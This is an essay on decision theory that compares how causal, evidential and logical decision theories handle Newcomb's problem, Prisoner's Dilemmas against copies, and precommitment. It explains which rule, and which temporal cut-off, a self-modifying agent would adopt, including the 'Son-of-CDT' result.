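# Which decision rule a self-modifying agent adopts when it faces copies of itself

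## Copies, predictors and the choice of a decision rule

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. An agent is anything that selects acts in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a computer program. Most decision theorists accept that an agent should maximize expected value. To do this, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds the products, and chooses the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, and the disagreement matters most when others can copy the agent or predict what it will do.

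People seldom deal with copies or predictors of themselves, but programs may do so often, because other agents can duplicate or inspect their source code, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. A program may also be able to rewrite its own decision rule. It then has to decide what to do when it meets a copy of itself, and it may have to choose beforehand which rule to follow when that happens.

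### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected value

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle behind most of the debate, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes hold.

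Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act that, taken as news, gives the highest expected value:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is its value, and P(o | a) is its probability given that the agent does a. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through the case in *Functional Decision Theory* for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so an agent following EDT takes one box.

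Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Its formula differs in one place:

V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The term do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to a in a model of the world and letting only the effects of the act change. Everything else, including the past, keeps the probability it had. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* repeats a familiar pair of sentences that illustrates the distinction between learning about an event and changing it. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is an inference from news. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about what follows from changing one event, and a person can accept the inference while denying this claim.

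Let p be the probability that the million is already in the opaque box. The agent's act has no effect on p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever p is. A competent predictor predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty.

One-boxers argue that agents who take one box nearly always leave as millionaires, while agents who take both nearly never do. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards a foolish disposition, and that an agent in front of the boxes cannot change the disposition it was predicted to have. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, adds that a two-boxer can consistently wish she were a one-boxer, because she would be wishing for the one-boxer's options without approving of the one-boxer's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the problem is fair because the predictor responds only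 to what the agent will do, not to the reasoning behind it. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% of philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one, according to Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

Joyce's reply has different implications when the agent is a program. A person who wishes to have been another type can usually do little about it, but a program that can rewrite itself can act on the wish if it gets the chance early enough.

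### A copy in place of the predictor

The second problem swaps the predictor for another player. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
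|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic program on the same information, their choices must match, though neither causes the other. Under CDT, the agent assigns a fixed probability p to the copy cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p, and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defection is worth one unit more at every value of p, so both copies defect and each receives 1. Under EDT, the agent conditions on its own act. It expects 2 if it cooperates, because the copy will too, and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

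This is the same split as before, and Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the underlying problem is also the same. He rewrote the dilemma so that each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner declines the thousand. For each prisoner, this is Newcomb's problem with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watch, and a fellow prisoner who thinks alike already serves as such a replica. Lewis held that the rational prisoner takes the thousand however alike the two are, because taking it doesn't affect whether that prisoner receives the million.

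The conflict also doesn't depend on perfect copies. Suppose the two choices match with probability m, whichever act the agent picks. With Lewis's sums of money, declining the thousand has the higher evidential value once m exceeds 0.5005. The payoffs in the table are less lopsided. With those, cooperation is worth 2m and defection 3 − 2m, so an evidential agent cooperates only if m is above 0.75. At a 90% match, the values are 1.8 and 1.2. The correlation needed to change the choice therefore depends on the payoffs, and a rule for dealing with copies has to handle approximate copies as well as exact ones.

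Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that keeps CDT's method of intervening on a model but changes what the agent intervenes on. An LDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, functional decision theory, the agent replaces do(a) with do(this algorithm outputs a). They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. No signal passes between them, yet if one correctly shows 7336, the other cannot correctly show something else. The agent therefore cooperates with its copy and takes one box. But it does not take every correlation into account. Suppose a lesion gives people a taste for smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent abstains because smoking would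 be evidence that it has the lesion. An LDT agent smokes, because the lesion neither runs nor models its reasoning. Many versions of LDT also select a whole policy, meaning an act for every possible observation, rather than a single act. A large gap in the theory is that its proponents have no general method for finding out which facts depend on an algorithm's output. MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet specify, even in principle, how such an agent would learn what it needs to know.

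### From acts to rules

All the calculations so far rank acts at the moment of acting. An agent can also rank rules for future acts, using formulas of the same form. For a rule r, an evidential agent uses P(o | adopting r) and a causal agent uses P(o | do(adopt r)). The agent uses its current decision theory to evaluate all the candidates, including that theory itself. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly treat the choice of decision procedure as another decision problem.

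An agent can adopt a rule by overwriting its own code, by building a second agent and handing control to it, or by leaving its code alone and binding itself from outside. In Arbital's example of outside binding, an agent expecting Newcomb's problem pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the clear box behind. If all three methods work, each produces one-boxing tomorrow and gives a predictor who looks tonight the same grounds for forecasting it. Their expected values are therefore equal, apart from differences in cost and in the chance of failure. A full rewrite amounts to a binding commitment that covers every situation rather than one. Self-modification in the broad sense includes all three methods, with a *parent* that chooses the rule and a *successor* that later acts under it.

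Ranking rules can give a different answer from ranking acts because adopting a rule may have effects before the agent performs the act that the rule governs. If an agent adopts a one-boxing rule this afternoon, a predictor who examines it tonight will find that rule and can fill the boxes accordingly. The act of one-boxing tomorrow comes too late to affect their contents. An agent can therefore have reason to adopt a rule requiring an act that its original theory would count as wrong when the time came, which is why replacing CDT is often the best choice by CDT's own standard.

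### Before and after the rewrite

Three kinds of party can be correlated with the agent. A *copy* is another system that runs the same decision algorithm. It need not resemble the agent physically: Lewis allowed that a replica could be bits in a computer, beads on an abacus, or a working model at a scale of 1:148. Nor must it share the agent's past, since two programmers who have never met could write the same algorithm. A *fork* is a copy that shares the agent's history up to the moment they split. Forks start out identical but may diverge as they observe different things. A *predictor* forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. It may make the forecast by running the agent's code, in which case it contains a copy, or by reasoning about the code without running it.

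The timing of a predictor's scan also matters to an agent choosing a decision rule. Arbital gives the example of a program that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am. If one predictor scans the program at 6am and another at 8am, the rewrite causally affects only the 8am scan and the forecast based on it. Both predictors may announce their forecasts at 9am and be equally accurate, because the one with the 6am scan can work out from it how the program will rewrite itself.

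An agent and its fork make matching choices whether the fork splits off before or after the agent chooses its decision rule, but for different reasons. A fork that splits off at 8am inherits the rule its parent adopted at 7am. A fork that split off at 6am does not inherit that rule, but it gains its own power to rewrite at 7am and adopts the same rule because it runs the same algorithm on the same considerations. A correlation arises *before* the choice of rule if the copying or scanning took place before that choice, no matter how late the copy acts or the predictor gives its prediction.

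Soares and Fallenstein observe that an outside programmer who can edit one copy without changing the other, after the copying and before the game, should make the edited copy defect. The edit breaks the match, and the other copy's choice no longer depends on anything in the edited one. In the earlier fork, the program rewrites itself while its fork does the same, so the two still match afterwards. The theories disagree about whether the program should regard the fork's rewrite as fixed, like the unedited copy's choice, or as changing together with its own.

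### What the copies want

All this matters mainly because copies can want different things. If each copy's goal is "maximise my payoff", "my" refers to a different system in each, so the two can have opposed interests despite identical code. Soares and Fallenstein build their example around such self-regarding agents. Even when their agent cooperates under LDT, it does so only for its own payoff and places no value on its copy's.

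Suppose instead that both copies want the units for the same purpose, such as curing a disease, and neither cares which of them holds the units. Then only the total matters, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does, and 2 if neither does. A causal agent that thinks its copy will cooperate with probability p values cooperation at 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, and defection at 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperation is better by one unit whatever the copy does. Agents using EDT or LDT also cooperate, because they compare 4 for mutual cooperation with 2 for mutual defection. The payoffs in the table have not changed, but with these values the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

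If a causal agent values its own payoff fully and its copy's payoff at a fraction w, it does better by cooperating once w exceeds one half, whatever the copy does. Mild concern for the copy, with w below one half, does not remove the dilemma.

Copies that share a goal can still fail to coordinate on the better of two plans, because a causal agent that expects its copy to follow the worse plan may follow it too. Shared goals among copies also don't help against a predictor with different goals. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has no partner whose payoff it could add to its own, so whether to take the extra $1,000 remains in dispute. When a correlation arose therefore matters most to self-regarding copies and to agents whose predictors have different goals from their own.

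When a self-modifying agent is about to fix the rule for its later choices, it has to decide which of its correlations with copies and predictors its successor should count. A limit on which correlations the successor counts is a *cut-off*, and the moment of rewriting is an obvious place to put it. Which rule and which cut-off would the agent adopt if it reasons causally, evidentially or by policy? And can anyone defend the cut-off on principle if the correlations on either side differ only in whether the copying came before or after the agent gained the power to rewrite itself?

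## 1978 to 2010: causal decision theory advises against its own use

By CDT's own formula, a causal agent that hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined the agent should turn itself into a one-boxer, and should be willing to pay a good deal for the chance to do so. Some philosophers conclude that CDT cannot be the correct theory of rational choice, while others conclude only that a predictor can make irrationality profitable.

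### What a commitment is worth

Suppose an agent learns of the game on Monday, the predictor examines it on Tuesday, and it chooses on Wednesday. On Monday it can bind itself to take only the opaque box. The predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent is going to make, and can detect a binding as easily as a natural inclination. If the agent binds itself, it expects $1,000,000 × p. If it does not, it will take both boxes on Wednesday, as CDT requires, and it expects $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). The commitment is worth the difference:

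1,000,000p − [1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)] = 2,000,000p − 1,001,000

This is positive when p is above 0.5005, so a causal agent has reason to bind itself even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. The commitment is worth $199,000 at p = 0.6 and $979,000 at p = 0.99.

An evidential agent uses the same figures on Wednesday to compare the two acts. The causal agent can use them on Monday because the binding helps cause Tuesday's prediction. By Wednesday the prediction has been made, so the causal agent would pay up to $1,000 to escape the binding. It valued the binding at $979,000 on Monday and now values it at minus $1,000, although its goals are the same and it has learned nothing about the contents of the box.

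The agent need not be sure that it is committing before the predictor examines it. Let s be the probability, on Monday, that the examination is still to come. If it is, the commitment gains $979,000 at 99% accuracy; if not, it loses the $1,000 in the clear box. The expected gain is 980,000s − 1,000, which is positive when s is above roughly one in a thousand.

A CDT agent sees no value in a commitment that is merely correlated with a good outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing a 2004 paper by the philosopher Simon Burgess, compare an offer to bind oneself to one-boxing with an offer to bind oneself never to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent would eagerly accept the first offer, because binding itself raises its chance of finding the million. It would reject the second, even if the ban took effect before any cancer had spread, because giving up smoking would deprive it of a pleasure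 without improving its chance of survival.

A CDT agent also has reason to bind itself in advance in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city if she believes that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Death is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so the driver will probably leave it behind. If she is equally accurate about truths and lies, an agent bound to pay expects to lose $10,990 and an agent that will not pay expects to lose $990,000. Binding is therefore worth $979,010. An EDT agent also has reason to bind itself in the desert, because once it is safely in the city, paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000, and it would refuse.

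The gain can also be small. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will do the agent $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts payment. An agent that would pay loses $1,000. An agent bound to refuse loses $1,000,000 if she wrongly predicts that it will pay, which happens with probability e. Binding itself to refuse therefore saves the agent 1,000 − 1,000,000e dollars on average, which is $100 when e is 0.0009 and nothing when e is 0.001.

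### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers' argument from their winnings is known as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) gave the two-boxers' usual reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) developed it. Lewis wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational act causes the reward.

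Lewis then asked whether a predictor could also make people rich for acts that are irrational by the one-boxers' own standard. He showed that this supposition leads to a contradiction. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there given that it takes one box, and y the same probability given that it takes both. Under EDT, one-boxing is irrational if x is less than y + 0.001, since the clear box holds a thousandth of a million. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that it will leave the million only for agents about to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, x is close to 1 and y close to 0, which makes one-boxing rational. If it is two-boxing, x is close to 0 and y close to 1, which makes two-boxing rational. If the acts are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Then x and y are both close to 0 and two-boxing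 is ahead by $1,000, so the acts are not tied.

An evidential agent therefore can't expect, while it is still choosing, that a choice it considers irrational will be rewarded, whereas a causal agent can. Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers could consistently reject the two-boxers' excuse, and he called the debate a standoff.

His proof concerns an agent that does not yet know what the predictor has put in the boxes. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential agent that sees the million takes the $1,000 as well, because it already knows what the other box contains and leaving the $1,000 would give it no further evidence. Reliable predictors therefore seldom put in the million for evidential agents. *Riches and Rationality* uses this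 point in a dialogue between Chloe, who has just taken both boxes, and the richer Erica. Chloe says the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her, then reminds her of an earlier round with transparent boxes. An evidential agent that leaves the transparent game with $1,000 has to make the same excuse, that there was less money in front of it.

On Wednesday the agent can truthfully say that there is no million to choose, but this excuses it only if it never had a chance to affect what went into the box. Our agent had that chance on Monday, before the contents were settled. If it didn't bind itself then, it made a mistake by the standards of CDT.

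### Acquiring a disposition and acting on it

Moral philosophers had been arguing over a related question, whether it is rational to do something if it is rational to become disposed to do it. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, discusses two farmers whose crops will be ready a week apart. Both would gain from harvesting together. But the farmer whose crops will be ready first has no feeling for his neighbour and is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning her help once he has received it. She will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will reciprocate, and she is good at judging sincerity.

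The farmer can't sincerely give an assurance that he will do what he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. If his reasons come only from the consequences of each act at the time he performs it, he will harvest alone and do worse. Gauthier proposed that the farmer instead assess whole courses of action. Giving the assurance and honouring it is the best course he can choose. Giving it and then breaking it would be better still, but he can't choose that course as a whole, because an assurance is sincere only if he intends to keep it.

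Gauthier rejected the objection that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. He argued that being rational doesn't limit someone's abilities the way being a poor liar does. On his view, a rational person chooses among possible acts according to reasons, and if choosing well by those reasons predictably defeats the aim behind them, something is wrong with the account of the reasons. He conceded that, because people deliberate from changing points in time, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always serve the aim best.

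Gauthier's rule, which he called "constrained maximization," tells agents to keep mutually beneficial agreements in Prisoner's Dilemmas and otherwise maximize their own utility. Darwall points out that Gauthier argued both that agents benefit from accepting this rule and that, because they should accept it, it is the correct theory of rational conduct.

Parfit (2001) rejected this inference in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One makes a practice of threatening to set off a bomb, and the other sensibly acquires a disposition to ignore threats to avoid becoming a slave. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the victim should keep the coconut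 and die.

Gauthier had accepted that conclusion at first, but later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit changed the example to meet this condition. In his new version, the disposition once saved the victim's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was still beneficial overall, yet it seems absurd to die for the coconut minutes before being freed. Gauthier could require instead that the disposition be beneficial at the time of the act. That would avoid the absurd result in the bomb case, but it would also no longer be rational for the farmer to keep his promise, because once his neighbour has done her share, being trustworthy only makes him worse off. Parfit concluded that no version of Gauthier's principle made it rational to keep promises without also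 recommending pointless deaths.

In Parfit's second example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it and knows what it does, realises that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them is irrational, even though he was rational to take the drug and acquire the disposition that led him to do it.

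A causalist can describe a self-modifying agent in the same way. The parent is rational to adopt a one-boxing rule, and the successor's one-boxing is irrational, just as the drugged man's acts are. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts, and judging the successor's act irrational doesn't change what the parent should do. Parfit notes that the ordinary self-interest theory and Gauthier's theory agree about which dispositions to acquire and disagree only about whether acting on them is rational. A causalist and a follower of Gauthier could therefore recommend that a program make the same edit to its code but judge its later behaviour differently. Human beings may find such a change harder to make because, as Gauthier suggested, someone may be unable to form an intention they consider irrational. A program can overwrite its code without approving of what its successor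 will do.

Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to a version of Gauthier's argument that began from the ordinary self-interest theory. If that theory is true, any theory incompatible with it is false, including one that it implies people should believe. If it is false, the fact that it implies people should believe another theory doesn't support that other theory. Applied to CDT, the objection blocks any argument that a successor's rule must be correct because CDT favours adopting it. It doesn't rule out the more modest argument that CDT is incorrect because it implies agents should abandon it, but that argument needs a separate premise about what a correct theory must be like.

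### Self-recommendation as a test

Yudkowsky and Soares supply such a premise, which is that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because it advises an agent to stop using CDT for future dilemmas, though not for those already under way. They cite a 2008 paper by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius for this result. They report that Burgess and Joyce accept the result and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they would rather keep the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of rational choice endorses. They also argue that, whatever the word means, agents who choose as they would have bound themselves to choose end up with more of what they want.

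They allow that an agent could get some of these benefits by making commitments. But commitments take foresight and can cost money, and an agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction is made has missed its chance. Functional decision theory, their version of LDT, has the agent act as though it had made the best commitment beforehand. They list Gauthier's paper and the philosopher Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) among earlier works with similar ideas. They also ask whether a parent who wanted their daughter to prosper would hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from her. A causalist can reply that the parent should hide them, for the same reason that Parfit's victim of robbery should take the drug, so the example persuades only someone who already doubts that the best theory to have can differ from the correct one.

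EDT has a related problem, which is that evidential agents can expect to suffer from learning more. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Arntzenius and a 1982 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms for this point. Before a game with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If it can't see whether the million is there, it will take one box, and a predictor who foresees this will fill that box. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because a rational agent should be able to ignore information it doesn't want to use.

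An obvious difficulty with the test is that the right incentives could make almost any rule profitable to adopt. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It usually does badly, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards only the agents that follow it. Every other theory, including theirs, would then advise an agent to switch to the alphabetical rule if the agent could do so before the prediction. No theory can recommend itself in all circumstances, so CDT's failure to recommend itself in some of them isn't enough to refute it.

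Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky's advice to start with the agents who leave with the most money and infer from them what is reasonable. If a demon scanned people's brains and tortured everyone above a minimal level of rationality, it would be good to be irrational, but irrational choices would still not be reasonable. A commenter replied that this demon punishes people for how they think, whereas the theories at issue are meant for situations where the world responds only to what an agent would do.

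Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to restrict their test to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair, but the alphabetical predictor's is not, because that predictor looks at the decision rule itself. CDT therefore recommends against itself in a fair problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does so.

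The argument depends on the restriction to fair problems, and nobody had defined "fair" exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows their theory and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on acts, so the game is fair by the informal definition. But an agent that follows their theory always loses, while a causal agent might win. They think that the game is intuitively unfair and that each theory should face a copy of its own follower, but they have no general method for converting one such game into another. Until someone finds one, a causalist can suspect that "fair" excludes the problems on which Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would do badly and keeps those on which CDT does badly.

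### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a different defence of CDT, which does not depend on calling any predictor unfair. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, examines a game that Arif Ahmed devised as an argument against the theory. The clear box is empty this time, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

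| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet "right"** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet "wrong"** | $75 | $75 |
| **Both boxes, bet "right"** | $25 | $25 |
| **Both boxes, bet "wrong"** | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". A causal agent that could settle the whole plan at once would therefore never bet "right". But when the time comes to bet, the agent is almost certain that the prediction was accurate, so it bets "right". Ahmed argues that this undermines the case for two-boxing. The usual reason for taking both boxes is that one should not knowingly choose an act when some identifiable alternative would leave one better off, yet here CDT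 leads the agent to choose a *sequence* of acts when an identifiable alternative sequence would leave it better off.

Schwarz answers that the reason for two-boxing was always to make the most of one's present situation. An agent making the first choice doesn't control its later bet, so it should treat that bet like somebody else's choice. Similarly, two players who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Schwarz defines "dynamic consistency" as the principle that a plan is rational to choose if and only if each of its acts is rational to carry out when its turn comes. He argues that a failure of this principle need not be a fault in the agent's decision theory if the agent never controls the whole plan.

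Schwarz's sequel, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee the choice to toss but not the result. Schwarz assumes a version of CDT on which an agent may choose only an act that still looks best once it expects to choose it, and must pick the best of these if there are several. An agent making its choices one at a time can take one box and bet "right". It expects to find the $100 and win the bet, for $125 in total. An agent that had to choose a whole plan could not choose this one. If it expected to follow the plan, it would expect the box to be full, and would then prefer to take both boxes and bet "wrong" for $175. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 if the predictor's guess about the coin is right half the time.

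In this game the agent does better without the power to bind its later choices, and Schwarz says an agent that has this power should not use it. He also shows that, under his version of CDT and some further assumptions, the agent could rationally carry out a stable plan unless having control over the whole sequence is itself bad news about what the predictor has provided.

Schwarz's games don't include a commitment made before the prediction, but his reasoning carries over to one. The agent can affect what goes into the box on Monday but not on Wednesday, so a theory about making the most of each situation would unsurprisingly favour different things on the two days. This argument assumes that an agent controls only its present act and what that act causes. Proponents of LDT deny this, because they think the agent controls the output of its algorithm inside the predictor on Tuesday as much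 as it does on Wednesday. Schwarz's defence therefore shows that CDT is coherent given that assumption, but it doesn't give someone who rejects the assumption a reason to accept it.

Schwarz warns that considering whole plans distorts the situation of someone who can't choose one. That warning doesn't apply to a program that can overwrite its decision rule on Monday. CDT tells such a program to make the rewrite, whether or not the mismatch with its advice on Wednesday is a fault in the theory.

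## 2009 to 2016: the rule a causal agent adopts, and its cut-off

A causal agent that can rewrite itself before a prediction is made has good reason to become a one-boxer, but it needn't become one in every game. Yudkowsky (2009) outlined timeless decision theory, an early version of LDT, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He also claimed, without arguing for it there, that a CDT agent that can modify itself turns into a "crippled and inelegant form" of this theory.

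Later discussion gave the rewrite a specific time, which makes it easier to see what the crippled form lacks. Arbital's example is a program that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. It would choose a successor that takes one box if the predictor scanned it after 7am, and both boxes if the scan came earlier. The successor would also cooperate with a selfish clone made after 7am and defect against one made before. Logical decision theorists call this successor Son-of-CDT. In Arbital's summary, it follows LDT for correlations that form after the rewrite and CDT for earlier ones.

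### Ranking rules by their effects

The rule follows from CDT's own formula. At time t, a causal parent values each candidate rule r at

V(r) = Σ P(o | do(adopt r at t)) × U(o)

Intervening on the rewrite changes the probabilities only of events that the rewrite causes. Events before t, and later events that the rewrite doesn't influence, have the same probability under every rule the parent considers.

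Suppose the parent expects its successor to play two Newcomb games. In one, the predictor scanned the parent some time ago and works from that old scan. In the other, the predictor will scan the successor's new code. Both predictors are right 99% of the time. Let q be the parent's probability that the old-scan predictor has put the million in its box. A rule can refer to the date of the scan, so the parent has four combinations to compare. Their expected values in dollars are:

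| Rule | Old-scan game | New-scan game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both boxes in each game (CDT)** | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000q + 12,000 |
| **One box in each game (LDT)** | 1,000,000q | 990,000 | 1,000,000q + 990,000 |
| **Both boxes with the old scan, one with the new (Son-of-CDT)** | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000q + 991,000 |
| **One box with the old scan, both with the new** | 1,000,000q | 11,000 | 1,000,000q + 11,000 |

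Son-of-CDT takes both boxes in the old-scan game and one box in the new-scan game. The first choice adds $1,000 whatever q is, because no rule adopted now can affect what the boxes contain. The second adds $979,000, because that game's predictor will read the new code.

The parent can also estimate q. A good predictor can tell from the old scan that a causal program will adopt Son-of-CDT and take both boxes, so q is about 0.01 and the parent expects $1,001,000 from the two games. A program whose old code would lead it to adopt LDT has a q of 0.99 and expects $1,980,000. A causal parent can accept both figures and still reject LDT, because switching would not raise its own q. With q at 0.01, LDT's expected payoff is $1,000,000, which is $1,000 less than Son-of-CDT's.

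As Arbital points out, the parent doesn't need to know which dilemmas its successor will meet, because it can adopt a general instruction instead of a list of exceptions. Soares and Fallenstein describe this instruction as always taking, from time t onwards, the act that would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. They conclude that the successor will score well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after t but still score badly in those that began before it.

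The successor won't always know whether a predictor scanned it before or after the rewrite. As with a commitment of uncertain timing, taking one box gains much more if the scan came after than it loses if the scan came before, so the successor should take one box unless it is almost sure that the scan came before. Cooperating with a fork of unknown age requires a much higher probability that the fork split off after the rewrite. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a policy of cooperating gains one unit if the fork split off after the rewrite and loses one unit if it split off before. The successor should therefore cooperate only if it thinks the later split is more likely than not.

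This derivation assumes that the parent cares only about outcomes. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money could persuade it to act as if its choice controlled a box that is already full or empty. That agent keeps CDT only because its goals place enormous value on reasoning in a certain way. He adds that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utilities of abstract decision algorithms. One could show exactly that an agent would prefer a different algorithm only for particular problems, like the pair of games above.

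### A second chance to rewrite

Soares and Fallenstein use a case with four steps to show how the advice of CDT changes once copying has taken place:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies the agent.
3. The agent and its copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. The two play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At step 1, a causal agent can see that its copy will have whatever rule the agent has when it is copied. If the agent keeps its current rule, both will defect and it will receive 1. If it adopts a rule of cooperating with its copy, both will cooperate and it will receive 2, so it adopts that rule.

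Suppose the agent misses this chance and reaches step 3 still following CDT. Its goals, its opponent and the payoffs are the same, but the copy is now a separate system, so the agent can't change the copy's code by changing its own. As in the ordinary dilemma, defecting gets the agent one unit more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. The agent therefore declines to rewrite itself, its copy declines for the same reason, and each receives 1. The agent would even give up any amount less than one unit to prevent somebody from editing it into a cooperator.

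If both had rewritten themselves at step 3, each would have received 2, just as if the agent had done so at step 1. By Yudkowsky's test, an agent that would pay to settle on an act early is inconsistent over time if agents who settle on the same act late fare exactly as well. A causal theorist can reply that the timing matters because a rewrite at step 1 causes the copy to cooperate and a rewrite at step 3 doesn't. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and argues that an evidential theorist could equally well excuse a change of mind by saying that the same choice provides different evidence at different times. He thinks anyone who rejects this excuse should reject the causal one too. His test compares agents by what they end up with, which is the standard a causal theorist disputes, so it helps clarify the disagreement but does little to settle it.

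Soares and Fallenstein explain the change by distinguishing an agent's preferences from its "optimization target", which is its preferences together with its method of constructing counterfactuals. The preferences stay the same from step 1 to step 3, but the target changes because a CDT agent starts its counterfactuals from the present moment at each step. At step 1, CDT recommends preventing this change in the target.

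For this to work, the successor has to apply its new rule to rewriting its code as well as to playing, judging later rewrites by their value as seen from step 1. Suppose the agent at step 1 only added the line "cooperate with copies at step 4" and still used ordinary causal reasoning to decide on later changes to its code. At step 3, each copy would find that deleting the line gained it one unit. Both would delete it and again receive 1 each.

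Later generations inherit the cut-off. A Son-of-CDT program created by a rewrite at 7am might build a new agent at 10am. If the new agent used 10am as its cut-off, it would defect against forks that had split off at 8am, which the 7am parent wanted to prevent. Arbital's *Son of CDT* therefore describes all descendants of a Son-of-CDT agent as having the same "magic moment", when the original CDT agent first wrote code.

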